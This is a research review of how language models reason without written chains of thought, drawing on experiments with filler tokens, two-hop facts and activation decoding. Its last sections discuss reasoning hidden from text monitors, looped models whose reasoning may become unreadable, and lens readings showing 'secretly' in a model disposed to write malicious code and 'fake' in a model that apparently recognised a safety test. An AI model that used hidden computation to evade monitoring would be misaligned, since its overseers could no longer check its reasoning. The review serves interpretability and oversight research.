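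Karmim and colleagues invented 100,000 people, each with a friend, an enemy and six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of every person, which gave single facts. For one group, the training data also included statements that combined two facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about some people in that group and tested them on everyone else.

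The researchers tried nine formats for the additional training data. With the best format, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people who were in the exposed group but not in the fine-tuning data. For people who had appeared only in single-fact biographies, accuracy was 1%, although the model still recalled 82% of the single facts about them. A model with the Llama architecture gave similar results. The researchers expect larger models to fail in the same way, because adding parameters cannot supply a missing training signal.

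However, the 76% may not reflect much linking of facts. The formats that worked left out the friend's name, so they tied a person directly to a fact about the friend. Formats that always named the friend gave only 2%, and three-hop questions stayed at 1% to 2% throughout. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method of combining facts. If so, the experiment shows that this training failed to teach the skill, but not what the skill requires.

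The example of Kevin and Python is also hard to reconcile with the strict version of the claim. Models could often answer such questions even though they had never seen this Kevin in pretraining, let alone in a combined fact. Python, however, appears in many texts that mention it indirectly and then say something else about it. Perhaps only the second fact needs this kind of exposure. Karmim and colleagues could not test that, because the friends and enemies of the unexposed people were all unexposed too.

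In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did separate the two facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts made of arbitrary symbols. Some facts appeared both alone and in two-hop combinations, and the rest appeared only alone. They then tested the model on new combinations.

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
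| Seen in combinations | Seen in combinations | Eventually perfect |
| Seen only alone | Seen in combinations | Improved late in training |
| Seen in combinations | Seen only alone | Near chance |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near chance |

The failures all involve a second fact that appeared in training only on its own. When the model learns a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn that answer into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They were never trained to do this for facts that appeared only on their own. When Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers extra training on such facts, starting from internal representations instead of words, accuracy on the failing combinations rose substantially.

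This pattern fits the experiments with invented facts. Kevin's favourite language is a new first fact followed by a familiar second one, as in the second row of the table. Russ and Hay match the last row because both facts are new. The pattern would also explain why storing the invented facts in the right order did not help, since the upper layers may have held the second fact but been unable to look it up from the bridge entity. The comparison supports this explanation but does not prove it, because it is between a tiny model of symbols and large models of language.

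The exposure claim is therefore most plausible in a narrower form, that a model needs practice at using the second fact to continue from something it has just worked out. Ordinary text may provide plenty of that practice for well-known subjects. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that occur together in long natural documents could have the same effect as statements that combine them. Longer chains may require far more practice. *Opening the Black Box* cites research in which the training data required grew exponentially with the number of hops, although starting with easier questions reduced it considerably.

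A different architecture could reduce the need for practice. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers of their model share weights with the bottom four, so the model in effect ran the same four layers twice. The second pass could then look up any fact that the first could, and the model learned to handle all four kinds of combination. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, study looped transformers as a remedy for the same failure.

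Looping has moved beyond small experiments. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's Astra uses looped transformers, and that several safety experts feared other companies would adopt the technique and extend it until nobody could read their models' reasoning. The January 2026 scores come from earlier models and may be a poor guide to what a looped model can do. Looping can give a model a second chance to look up a fact, even if it adds little to the model's total depth.

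## Do meaningless extra tokens make immediate answers more accurate?

Several recent models answer more accurately when filler tokens separate the question from the answer. The gain is usually 5 to 15 percentage points on arithmetic, competition problems and multi-hop questions, and it reaches 30 points in one experiment. Many other models, including most released before 2024, gain little or nothing. Control experiments mostly suggest that the stronger models use the filler tokens to compute, but at least one small gain must have another cause.

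### Early tests found no benefit

Researchers can use filler tokens, such as a row of dots, to test why chains of thought help. If filler improved answers as much as written reasoning does, the words in the reasoning could hardly be the reason it helps. Lanham and colleagues tried this in 2023 in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and Kshitij Sachan ran similar tests the same year. According to Pfau and colleagues, filler generally did not improve on immediate answers in either set of tests. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 scored the same with or without filler on common question-answering and maths benchmarks.

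These results left open whether transformers are unable to use empty positions or whether those particular models had never learned to.

### Teaching a model to use dots

In *Think Before You Speak* (2024), Goyal and colleagues trained language models with a special "pause" token. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, models that saw pause tokens throughout pretraining improved on a range of benchmarks, but results were mixed when the tokens were introduced only in fine-tuning. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a related method in which a model learns to use abstract tokens, which have no meaning to a human reader, as its reasoning trace.

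Pfau and colleagues wanted to know what kinds of problem and training make plain dots useful. They trained small Llama models, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit strings. The answer is "True" if the list contains three strings whose digits, in every position, add up to a number ending in 0. For the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is "True" because the last three strings give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 in the first position and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 in the second.

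One way to find such a trio is to add up every pair, without carrying, and look for a third string that completes the trio. The six pairs here give 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90. The 83 comes from 10 and 73, and 27 completes that trio. Each pair can be added independently, so each dot can handle one pair, and the next layer can look for the third string.

Half the training examples had the pair sums written out, and the other half had dots in their place. With lists of six three-digit strings, the models learned the task with or without dots. With lists of twelve, the models with dots scored 100%. Those without dots scored 66%, which is close to chance on this task, even though they trained for five times as many passes through the data.

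The models learned to use the dots only when their training also included the written pair sums. Models that trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% on lists of fourteen, no better than models without dots. Pfau and colleagues also tried a more human style of written solution, which checked one digit position and went on to the next only if the first added up. With these solutions, eight of nine training runs failed to teach the models to use dots, presumably because each step depended on the one before, so the work could not be split among the dots.

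People usually write out reasoning in which each step depends on earlier ones, so ordinary text seemed unlikely to teach models to use filler. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler. They also expected integer addition to be too simple for filler to help large models.

### Recent models gain without special training

Greenblatt's results in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* overturned that expectation in December 2025, with some of the largest gains in arithmetic. After each problem, Greenblatt either added a count as filler (up to 300 for competition problems and up to 100 for generated arithmetic) or repeated the problem so that it appeared five or ten times in all. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 51.0% on the competition problems with filler, and from 46.8% to 58.7% on the arithmetic. The table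 gives the change in percentage points for selected models. Changes of less than about two points could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Competition, filler | Competition, repeats | Arithmetic, filler | Arithmetic, repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +5.8 | +6.0 | +11.9 | +13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +6.7 | +7.5 | +13.6 | +17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +7.2 | +6.6 | −21.4 | +15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +2.9 | +4.3 | +5.7 | +5.9 |
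| GPT-5.2 | +2.1 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +8.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.1 | +4.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +2.2 | +1.6 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

The gains are real but modest. Opus 4.5 reached 90.6% on the competition problems with written reasoning, and filler closed about an eighth of the gap between immediate answers and that score. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, which went from 19.2% to 21.9% with repeats. That model dates from early 2024, so the effect existed well over a year before Greenblatt's tests.

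Gemini 3 Pro's large drop on arithmetic with filler is hard to interpret. With some prompts, the model was much more likely to return reasoning, and Greenblatt marked those responses as wrong in the later multi-hop tests. Returned reasoning might also explain the arithmetic drop, since repeating the problem raised the model's score by 15 points.

In those multi-hop tests, reported in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a count to 300 had these effects.

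| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% → 60% | 18% → 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% → 31% | 5% → 7% |

These gains are surprising because each lookup depends on the one before, and filler tokens add no layers to the model. Filler may instead make each step more reliable, perhaps by letting the model repeat the same lookup at several positions. Hidden reasoning might explain Gemini's gains, but not those of Opus 4, which improved just as much on two-hop questions.

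In July 2026, Brauer and colleagues found accuracy gains in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The table compares accuracy without filler to accuracy with the best or near-best amount.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts added | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
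| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 was tested on a slightly easier version of the equations. In the example, da is 102 − 21 = 81, so the answer is 243 − 79 = 164. The real prompts also define other variables that the answer doesn't depend on. Only the question at the end specifies which variable is needed, which may be why extra positions after that point help so much.

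On the two-fact sums, adding a count after the question changed 135 of DeepSeek's 1,500 answers (9%) from wrong to right. Overall accuracy on this task rose by only about three points, so many other answers must have gone from right to wrong.

Brauer and colleagues also tested Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI trained to reason before answering. When they gave it an empty reasoning block and then filler, its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on two-fact sums and from 31% to 46% on equations. In another test, they told the model not to reason in words and let it write the filler itself. It followed the required format in 927 of 1,300 attempts and reasoned openly in only 1%. Accuracy on the equations was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% when the model wrote 25 dots, and 45.8% when it counted to 25. These figures exclude attempts that broke the format, which could bias the results if the model followed instructions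 more often on easy questions. However, counting raised accuracy about as much as the filler the researchers supplied.

### Which models and tasks benefit

DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on equations but almost nothing on Greenblatt's arithmetic, so a model that fails to benefit on one task may still benefit on another. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found the same in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They compared 13 models on four-digit multiplication and on arithmetic expressions like Greenblatt's, using a count to 100 as the extra tokens.

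Opus 4.5 gained 10.0 points on multiplication and 11.2 on arithmetic, which closely matches Greenblatt's result. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick gained 7.3 and 5.7 points on multiplication but did not improve significantly on arithmetic. A model may need some ability at a task before filler can help, but that can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V3.2 scored higher on arithmetic than Claude Sonnet 4.5 without filler, and only Sonnet improved.

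The largest gain in the comparison is probably spurious. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to go from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, but it wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of the responses in which it was supposed to count before answering. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those responses. If a model reasons mainly when a problem is hard, the responses that remain are mostly to easy problems, which raises the score. Opus 4.5 scored 67.4% when the researchers discarded the 61% of its responses that contained reasoning, but only 57% to 58% when they prevented nearly all reasoning by starting the answer for it. They could not start the answer for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5.

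Nobody has explained how ordinary training taught these models to use filler when Pfau's small models needed such specific examples. Baherwani and colleagues tried to teach Qwen3-235B to use it by rewarding correct answers after filler. On multiplication, the model soon settled on a few kinds of filler, such as colours, fruits and the radio alphabet ("alpha", "bravo", "charlie"). It also got better at multiplication, but filler gave it no lasting advantage over answering without it. Fine-tuning on examples didn't teach the model to benefit from filler either.

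### How much filler, and what kind?

Most of the benefit comes from the first few dozen tokens. These are Greenblatt's results for Opus 4.5.

| Filler | Generated arithmetic | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 45.2% |
| Count to 30 | 56.5% | 49.0% |
| Count to 100 | 58.7% | 50.5% |
| Count to 300 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| Count to 1,000 | 55.5% | 51.5% |
| Count to 3,000 | – | 50.2% |

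The gains from repeating the problem level off in the same way. A second copy of the arithmetic problem raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46.2% to 55.1%, and five copies and forty copies both gave 59.9%. Very long filler can lower accuracy. Short filler did not help GPT-4.1, and a count to 1,000 lowered its arithmetic accuracy from 15.8% to 11.0%. Brauer and colleagues saw the same rise, plateau and decline in the open-weight models.

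For Opus 4.5, the content of the filler hardly matters on competition problems. Accuracy was 51% with counting, 50% with dots and 51% with lorem ipsum dummy text. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, US states, animals and random characters. Nearly all helped Opus 4.5 on at least one of the two maths tasks and none hurt it, although random characters helped only with arithmetic.

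Qwen3-235B was much more sensitive. The kinds of filler that hurt its multiplication most when the prompt had no solved examples helped most when the prompt had five or ten. The order of the filler also mattered. When the task was to count the variables that a piece of code assigns, animal names helped more than Fibonacci numbers. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers kept most of that advantage, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone.

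Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems without filler, 92.1% with Fibonacci numbers as filler, and almost none with lists of animals, fruits or colours. The model could still multiply, but the word lists made it abandon the short answer format and produce very long outputs.

### Why repeats may work differently

Repeating the question lets the model read it a second time and also adds extra positions. In a second puzzle, Pfau and colleagues disguised the input numbers and revealed the key only in the last token, so the model could do little until it had read everything. Accuracy was 78.7% without a repeat, 93.6% with the input repeated after the key, and 95.1% with written steps.

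*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested the effect of repeating the prompt on seven commercial and open models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, in February and March 2025. Across 70 combinations of model and test, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 and never significantly reduced it. The threshold for significance was lenient, but chance alone would produce only a handful of significant improvements and about as many significant reductions.

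One test lists fifty names and then asks for the 25th. The model first processes the names before it reaches the question, but when the prompt is repeated, it processes them again with the question already in context. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3%. Repetition also helped more on multiple-choice questions when the options came before the question, which fits this explanation. Padding the prompt with dots to the same length as the repeated prompt did not help.

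Leviathan and colleagues asked the models not to reason but did not force an immediate answer, so their results are not directly comparable with Greenblatt's. Still, they suggest that a gain from repeating the problem is poor evidence that a model can use meaningless extra tokens. GPT-5.2 is a likely example, since it gained 8.3 points on arithmetic from repeats but only 1.2 from filler. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 gained about equally from both, so rereading the problem seems to help them little more than filler does.

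### Does filler only change how the model reads the prompt?

Language models are sensitive to wording, and Greenblatt told them in the prompt that the filler would "give you extra space to process the problem". A reader of the post objected that this wording might simply signal that a correct answer was important. Greenblatt then varied the wording for Opus 4.5 on the competition problems.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
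|---|---|
| No filler and no mention of it | 45.2% |
| No filler, but the prompt promises it | 45.8% |
| Filler with the usual explanation | 51.1% |
| Filler described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| Filler without any explanation | 50.4% |

Telling the model to expect filler, without including any, had almost no effect on accuracy. Actual filler improved accuracy however the prompt described it. The prompt's wording therefore cannot explain the gain, although the presence of filler might still act as a cue.

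Moving the filler in front of the question tests that possibility. The prompt still contains the same odd text, but the model cannot use those positions to work on a question it has not yet read. Baherwani and colleagues did this with Opus 4.5, with the word "pause" repeated as filler.

| Position of the filler | Multiplication | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| After the question | 80.7% | 52.5% |
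| Before the question | 73.4% | 44.2% |

Neither change in the last row is clearly different from zero. Brauer and colleagues also found no benefit from filler before the question in their tasks. This is strong evidence against the idea that unusual text merely makes the model more careful.

The results with scrambled filler are less clear. On the sums with one fact, Brauer and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 scored 72% with an ordered count or alphabet, about ten points less when the order was jumbled, and 54% without filler. If only the number of positions mattered, the order should have made no difference. They think the content of the filler doesn't matter as long as the sequence does not disrupt the model. A jumbled alphabet may take up some of the processing that a predictable one leaves free, but a prompt effect could also depend on order.

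The best evidence for the objection comes from Qwen3-235B. Baherwani and colleagues blocked attention from the filler positions to everything before them, so those positions had no access to the question. On multiplication without solved examples, the model scored 57.3% with no filler, 60.9% with about 100 tokens of counting as filler, and 60.7% with the same filler and attention blocked. The gain therefore persisted without any computation about the question at the filler positions.

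They suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention, or that the change in the answer's position had some effect. They also cite *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025), in which Shi and colleagues attributed similar gains to a shift in the activations of the multilayer perceptrons and reproduced the gains by intervening on the model directly.

An effect of this kind could also pass the placement test, because only filler after the question separates the question from the answer. But the gain in the blocking experiment was under four points, and the model tested benefits from filler in few settings. Explaining the 30-point gain on equations or Opus 4.5's gains in the same way would be a stretch without running the same test on those models.

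On sums of two facts, Greenblatt found that five copies of the question raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 64.7% to 84.7% when the prompt contained no solved examples. With ten examples and five copies, it scored 85.7%. The repeats apparently gave much of the benefit that examples normally give, and Greenblatt does not know why.

### Is the benefit limited to arithmetic?

Greenblatt's maths results cannot settle this. Filler helped even on word problems whose arithmetic a person would find easy, but arithmetic might still be what limits a model that has to answer immediately.

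Other tasks give better evidence. To find the last letter of the capital of Haryana, a model has to recall Chandigarh and pick out the "h", which requires no calculation. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 did this kind of task better with filler. Many multi-hop questions need only a trivial sum, such as adding an atomic number to 1900 to get a year, before the model recalls who won a prize. In the test where Qwen3-235B had to give the number of variables in a piece of code, all 17 kinds of filler helped.

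*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on general-knowledge and science questions with four small or medium-sized models. This is weaker evidence because the figure is the largest from many combinations of model, token and length, and the best token for one model differed between the two benchmarks. More than 64 copies of a special padding token severely reduced accuracy in three of the four models. On multiple-choice questions, such swings could come as easily from changes in how a model picks an option as from better reasoning.

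So the benefit extends beyond arithmetic, at least to recalling and combining facts. All these tasks have short answers that are easy to check, and most need only a few steps. Greenblatt suggests testing whether filler also helps a model judge if code is correct or contains a backdoor.

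## What do activations show the model computing before it answers?

On short problems, activations show many of the intermediate results that a person would write down. When DeepSeek V3 adds two atomic numbers with only dots as filler between the question and the answer, researchers can find both numbers in the activations at the dots, and replacing those activations pushes the model towards a different answer. Most of this evidence comes from Brauer and colleagues, who studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two models that answer more accurately with filler. They used copies compressed to about four bits per weight, after checking that filler still helped.

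### From the question to the dots to the answer

The model produces its answer at the last position in the prompt. In DeepSeek V3, 70% to 90% of that position's attention goes to the instructions and solved examples, with or without filler. On sums that involve one fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, the question's share of attention peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40, when there is no filler. With filler, that share drops to 3% or 4%, and the filler dots get 13% if there are ten and 18% if there are a hundred.

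The dots, in turn, give 5% to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and later dots attend to earlier ones. Information can therefore travel from the question to the dots and on to the answer. However, attention weights show only which positions a position draws from, not what information it receives. Models also tend to put surplus attention on positions that carry no useful information, so these weights alone don't show that the dots hold any.

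### Two numbers and their sum

Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position to see what the activations at the dots encode. They ignored all tokens except numbers and checked whether the top-ranked number was one the model needed. For tungsten plus carbon, those numbers are 74, 6 and 80. With ten dots, DeepSeek V3 correctly answered 244 of 1,000 questions of this kind. The table shows where each number was easiest to read in those 244 answers.

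| Number | Best position | Layer | How often it was the top-ranked number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | The label "Filler:", just after the question | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second atomic number | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | The answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The first atomic number is clearest at the start of the filler, the second is clearest later, and the sum appears in the last layers just before the answer. Kimi K2 shows the same general pattern, and so does DeepSeek V3 when the filler is a count or 50 dots. Without filler, the sum is still easy to read at the answer position, but the two atomic numbers are faint and not clearly separated.

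The sum almost has to score high at the answer position whenever the answer is correct, because layer 59 is one layer below the model's output. Its presence at the filler positions is more informative. Across those positions, the sum was among the two top-ranked numbers in 21.7% of DeepSeek V3's correct answers but only 2.0% of its wrong ones. For Kimi K2, the figures were 11.2% and 0.7%.

By contrast, the two atomic numbers were present even when the model answered incorrectly, and were easier to find in those cases. They held the top two places in 55% of DeepSeek V3's wrong answers and 34% of its correct ones, probably because the sum wasn't taking one of those places. When it answered incorrectly, the model had usually recalled 74 and 6 but failed to add them.

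On other tasks, models can fail at an earlier step. When the question was about the last letter of a capital city, the city's name was among the top two words in 58% of DeepSeek V3's correct answers and 48% of its wrong ones. For Kimi K2, the figures were 58% and 42%. Some of these errors therefore began with a failure to recall the city.

### Transplanting the contents of the dots

To test whether the model uses the numbers the lens finds at the dots, Brauer and colleagues copied the dots' keys and values from one run's key-value cache into another's, a form of activation patching.

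Suppose one question is Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and another is tungsten's atomic number plus 93, which is 167. The researchers run both, copy the keys and values of the dots at every layer from the tungsten run (the donor) into the Mozart run (the target), and let the target run answer. The question, instructions and solved examples still come from the Mozart run. If the dots were only spacers, copying them should not make the model more likely to answer 167.

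In 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the tokens the model could produce next. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of all cases, and in 22% of cases where the donor run was right and the target run was wrong. The effect was larger with more dots.

The result also held when the model had to calculate the intermediate number instead of recalling it. Across 409 pairs of systems of equations with the same arithmetic but different values for the intermediate variable, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15.

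A transplant might make many wrong numbers more likely simply by disrupting the run. To check this, the researchers tested whether it mattered which positions they replaced. They again used sums of two atomic numbers, now with 50 dots, and paired questions that shared the second element but not the first. They divided the filler positions by whether they had found the first number there with the logit lens in more than 15% of correct examples. The table gives the results for 405 pairs.

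| Transplanted positions | Number of positions | Rise of the donor's answer | Donor's answer given outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| All filler positions | 53 | 70 places | 7.4% |
| Positions where the lens finds the first number | 12 | 65 places | 4.4% |
| All other filler positions | 41 | 12 places | 0% |

Replacing 12 positions produced 93% of the effect. Replacing 41 positions had far less effect, though it should have had more if disruption were the cause. The same test on the second number gave a similar result, with 16 positions producing 85% of the effect. These results are strong causal evidence that the numbers found at the dots with the lens contribute to the answer.

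Most transplants still fail to swap the answer, probably because the original question remains in the prompt. The dots are only one of several sources of the answer, since the answer position can still attend to the question, and DeepSeek V3 gets about half of the one-fact sums right without any dots. After the transplant, the model has 35 from the question about Mozart and 74 from the dots, and this conflict may lead it to answer neither 128 nor 167. On the systems of equations, the transplant changed the answer in 35% of cases but produced the donor's answer in only 6%.

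Filler may also work differently in other models. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler's small benefit to Qwen3-235B on one multiplication test persisted even when the filler positions could not attend to the question. They also tested the model on counting variables in code, where animal names help it more than Fibonacci numbers do as filler. They copied activations from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers. Copying the activations for the whole filler at any tested layer up to layer 30 closed more than 90% of the accuracy gap. This is unsurprising, because copying them at the bottom layer is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names.

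Copying at layer 60 of Qwen3-235B's 94 layers closed 40% of the gap, and copying at layer 70 or above closed none of it, so the model must have used the filler below layer 70. Copying a single position had no effect at any layer. A probe could also predict the correct answer from the filler more often with animal names than with Fibonacci numbers, but only when it averaged over all the filler positions. Whatever helps the model seems to be spread across those positions.

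### Finding the steps without knowing them in advance

The tests on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 relied on knowing which numbers to look for. Someone auditing a model would not know them, so Brauer and colleagues built a decoding procedure that works without the correct answers or any training.

1. They record the activations at every layer and filler position.
2. They apply the logit lens in the upper half of the network. From each token's probability, they subtract its average over all examples of the same task, which removes tokens that always appear, such as formatting.
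3. They add up the results for each token and keep the 50 with the highest totals.
4. They give this list to another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ask what the first model was working on. This judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

The total for a token v is

score(v) = Σ [P(v | ℓ, p) − P̄(v | ℓ, p)],

where P is the probability from the logit lens at layer ℓ and position p, P̄ is the average over examples, and the sum runs over the layers and positions.

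For one question, the top of the list included the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "93", a Chinese expression for "number five", "5", "Np" and "Californ". Boron is element 5, neptunium (Np) is element 93, and californium is element 98, the sum of the other two numbers.

The table shows how often the procedure's top two guesses included the intermediate result, for questions the model answered correctly. A two-fact sum counted only if the procedure found both numbers.

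| Task and model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two facts added, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two facts added, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter of a name, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter of a name, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

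With Sonnet as the judge, the success rate was between 82% and 94% on every task. But Sonnet knows chemistry and geography, so it might have been guessing. To check this, the researchers first gave the judges lists from the wrong questions, and the judges named the right values only about 1% of the time. The researchers then altered the correct lists for the two-fact sums.

| What Sonnet received | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
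|---|---|---|
| Full list | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Numbers only | 36.4% | 73.1% |
| Full list, with the two correct numbers replaced by random ones | 39.2% | 28.2% |

Given only the numbers, Sonnet did no better than taking the top two. Brauer and colleagues conclude that it uses the words as context to choose among the listed candidates and doesn't produce the numbers itself. But it must sometimes supply numbers itself, because it still named both in 39% and 28% of cases after the researchers had removed them. It presumably saw "boron" and supplied the 5. Such a guess still shows what the model was working on, because the word also came from the model's activations, but it is weaker evidence that the number itself was there. The results without a judge are more reliable evidence of that. For DeepSeek V3, both atomic numbers were among the top ten numbers in 76.5% of cases.

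The systems of equations give the clearest view of a longer calculation, and they contain no context the judge could exploit. The variables have nonsense names and the starting values are random, so the model could not have memorized the answers. If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, then 3da − 79 is 164. The table uses this example to show how often the result of each step was among the top five numbers read from DeepSeek V3's filler.

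| Step | Value in the example | Found in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value, given in the question | 51 | 22% |
| First product | 102 | 42% |
| Middle variable | 81 | 95% |
| Second product | 243 | 86% |
| Answer | 164 | 65% |

The starting value may rarely appear in the activations because the question already contains it. The middle variable nearly always appears, even though the model has to calculate it. When the middle variable was not ranked first, the top-ranked number was the second product 67% of the time, the answer 14% of the time, and a number unrelated to the problem only 5% of the time.

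### Dots compared with written steps

Brauer and colleagues also used the systems of equations to compare three conditions, with 500 examples each. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 worked through the whole chain at the answer position, with the early steps in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With 25 dots, the steps appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers, but spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

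This fits the theoretical result that filler adds positions but no layers. Answering after filler therefore looks more like answering immediately, with extra positions for computation, than like working through a hidden chain of thought. The comparison is only visual and covers one task, so it doesn't establish that the model uses different methods with dots and with written steps.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

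The logit lens shows the sum appearing after the two numbers, but not how the network adds them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59 in its activations. The model uses several paths at the same time, rather than recalling a memorised answer or adding the last digits and carrying the one, as children learn at school.

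One path estimates the size of the answer by adding "about 36" and "about 60" to get "about 92". Another takes the last digits, 6 and 9, and uses a memorised table of one-digit sums to find that the answer ends in 5. Neither path alone determines the answer, but together they lead the model to 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers tested this account by suppressing parts of the calculation. When they suppressed the feature for a last digit of 6, the model confidently answered 98. It kept its estimate of the size, but the last digit was now what 9 + 9 would give. The account is incomplete, because by the same logic suppressing the 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

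Haiku uses the same table entry in texts that contain no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the entry for 6 and 9 helps Haiku predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the first volume. Replacing that entry with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Haiku has therefore memorised a small component that it can use in many calculations, rather than the answer to this particular sum.

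Haiku can also use the result of one latent computation in a further step, and completing (4 + 5) × 3 is an example simple enough to trace. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing "9", but signs that the expression continues activate other features, which use the 9 in the multiplication.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own internal method for doing it. An explanation requested after an immediate answer is therefore poor evidence of how the model reached that answer. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and a researcher needs several hours to understand the trace for one prompt of a few dozen words.

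### What these methods can miss

Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate results are things with names, such as numbers, elements or cities. The logit lens can reveal a value only if the unembedding step turns it into a recognisable token. It would miss information held in attention patterns, or in parts of the activation that don't correspond to words. A probability distribution over several options has no single name, and an intention to deceive might show up only as a scatter of related words.

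Compression to four bits doesn't seem to explain the results. On DeepSeek V3's official eight-bit version, the two atomic numbers and their sum were about as easy to read, although the best position for the second number moved by four places. The choice of lens also made little difference. Brauer and colleagues repeated the measurement with the Jacobian lens, introduced by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Each number appeared at the same layer and position, with success rates within about two percentage points.

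The logit lens treats an activation in the middle of the network as if it were already in the format of the last layer. The Jacobian lens first translates it. For each layer, researchers measure how a small change in the activation h would alter the final-layer activations at the same position and later ones, then average this over 1,000 texts. The result is a matrix J, and the lens computes

softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

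where W is the unembedding matrix. The top tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later.

Gurnee and colleagues used this lens to look for concepts that a model uses but doesn't write. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it wrote only the numbers, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done". When they suppressed the representations the lens identifies, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This suggests that these unwritten concepts matter for multi-step computation beyond arithmetic.

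The lens also detected some of the less tangible states that Brauer and colleagues expected to be difficult to detect. It showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code, and "fake" and "fictional" when a model had apparently recognised a safety test. However, the basic version covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

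### Can people oversee a model by reading its text?

A monitor that reads only the text cannot detect any of these calculations. A row of dots looks the same whether the model is adding atomic numbers or computing something its developers would object to. Baherwani and colleagues tested a harmless version of this problem by telling Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two four-digit numbers, but to reply "N/A" if the product was odd. To follow the rule, the model had to determine whether the product was odd before writing any of the answer. It correctly replied "N/A" to 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with a count to 100 as filler. On the multiplications it did answer, it was just as accurate with the count as without it.

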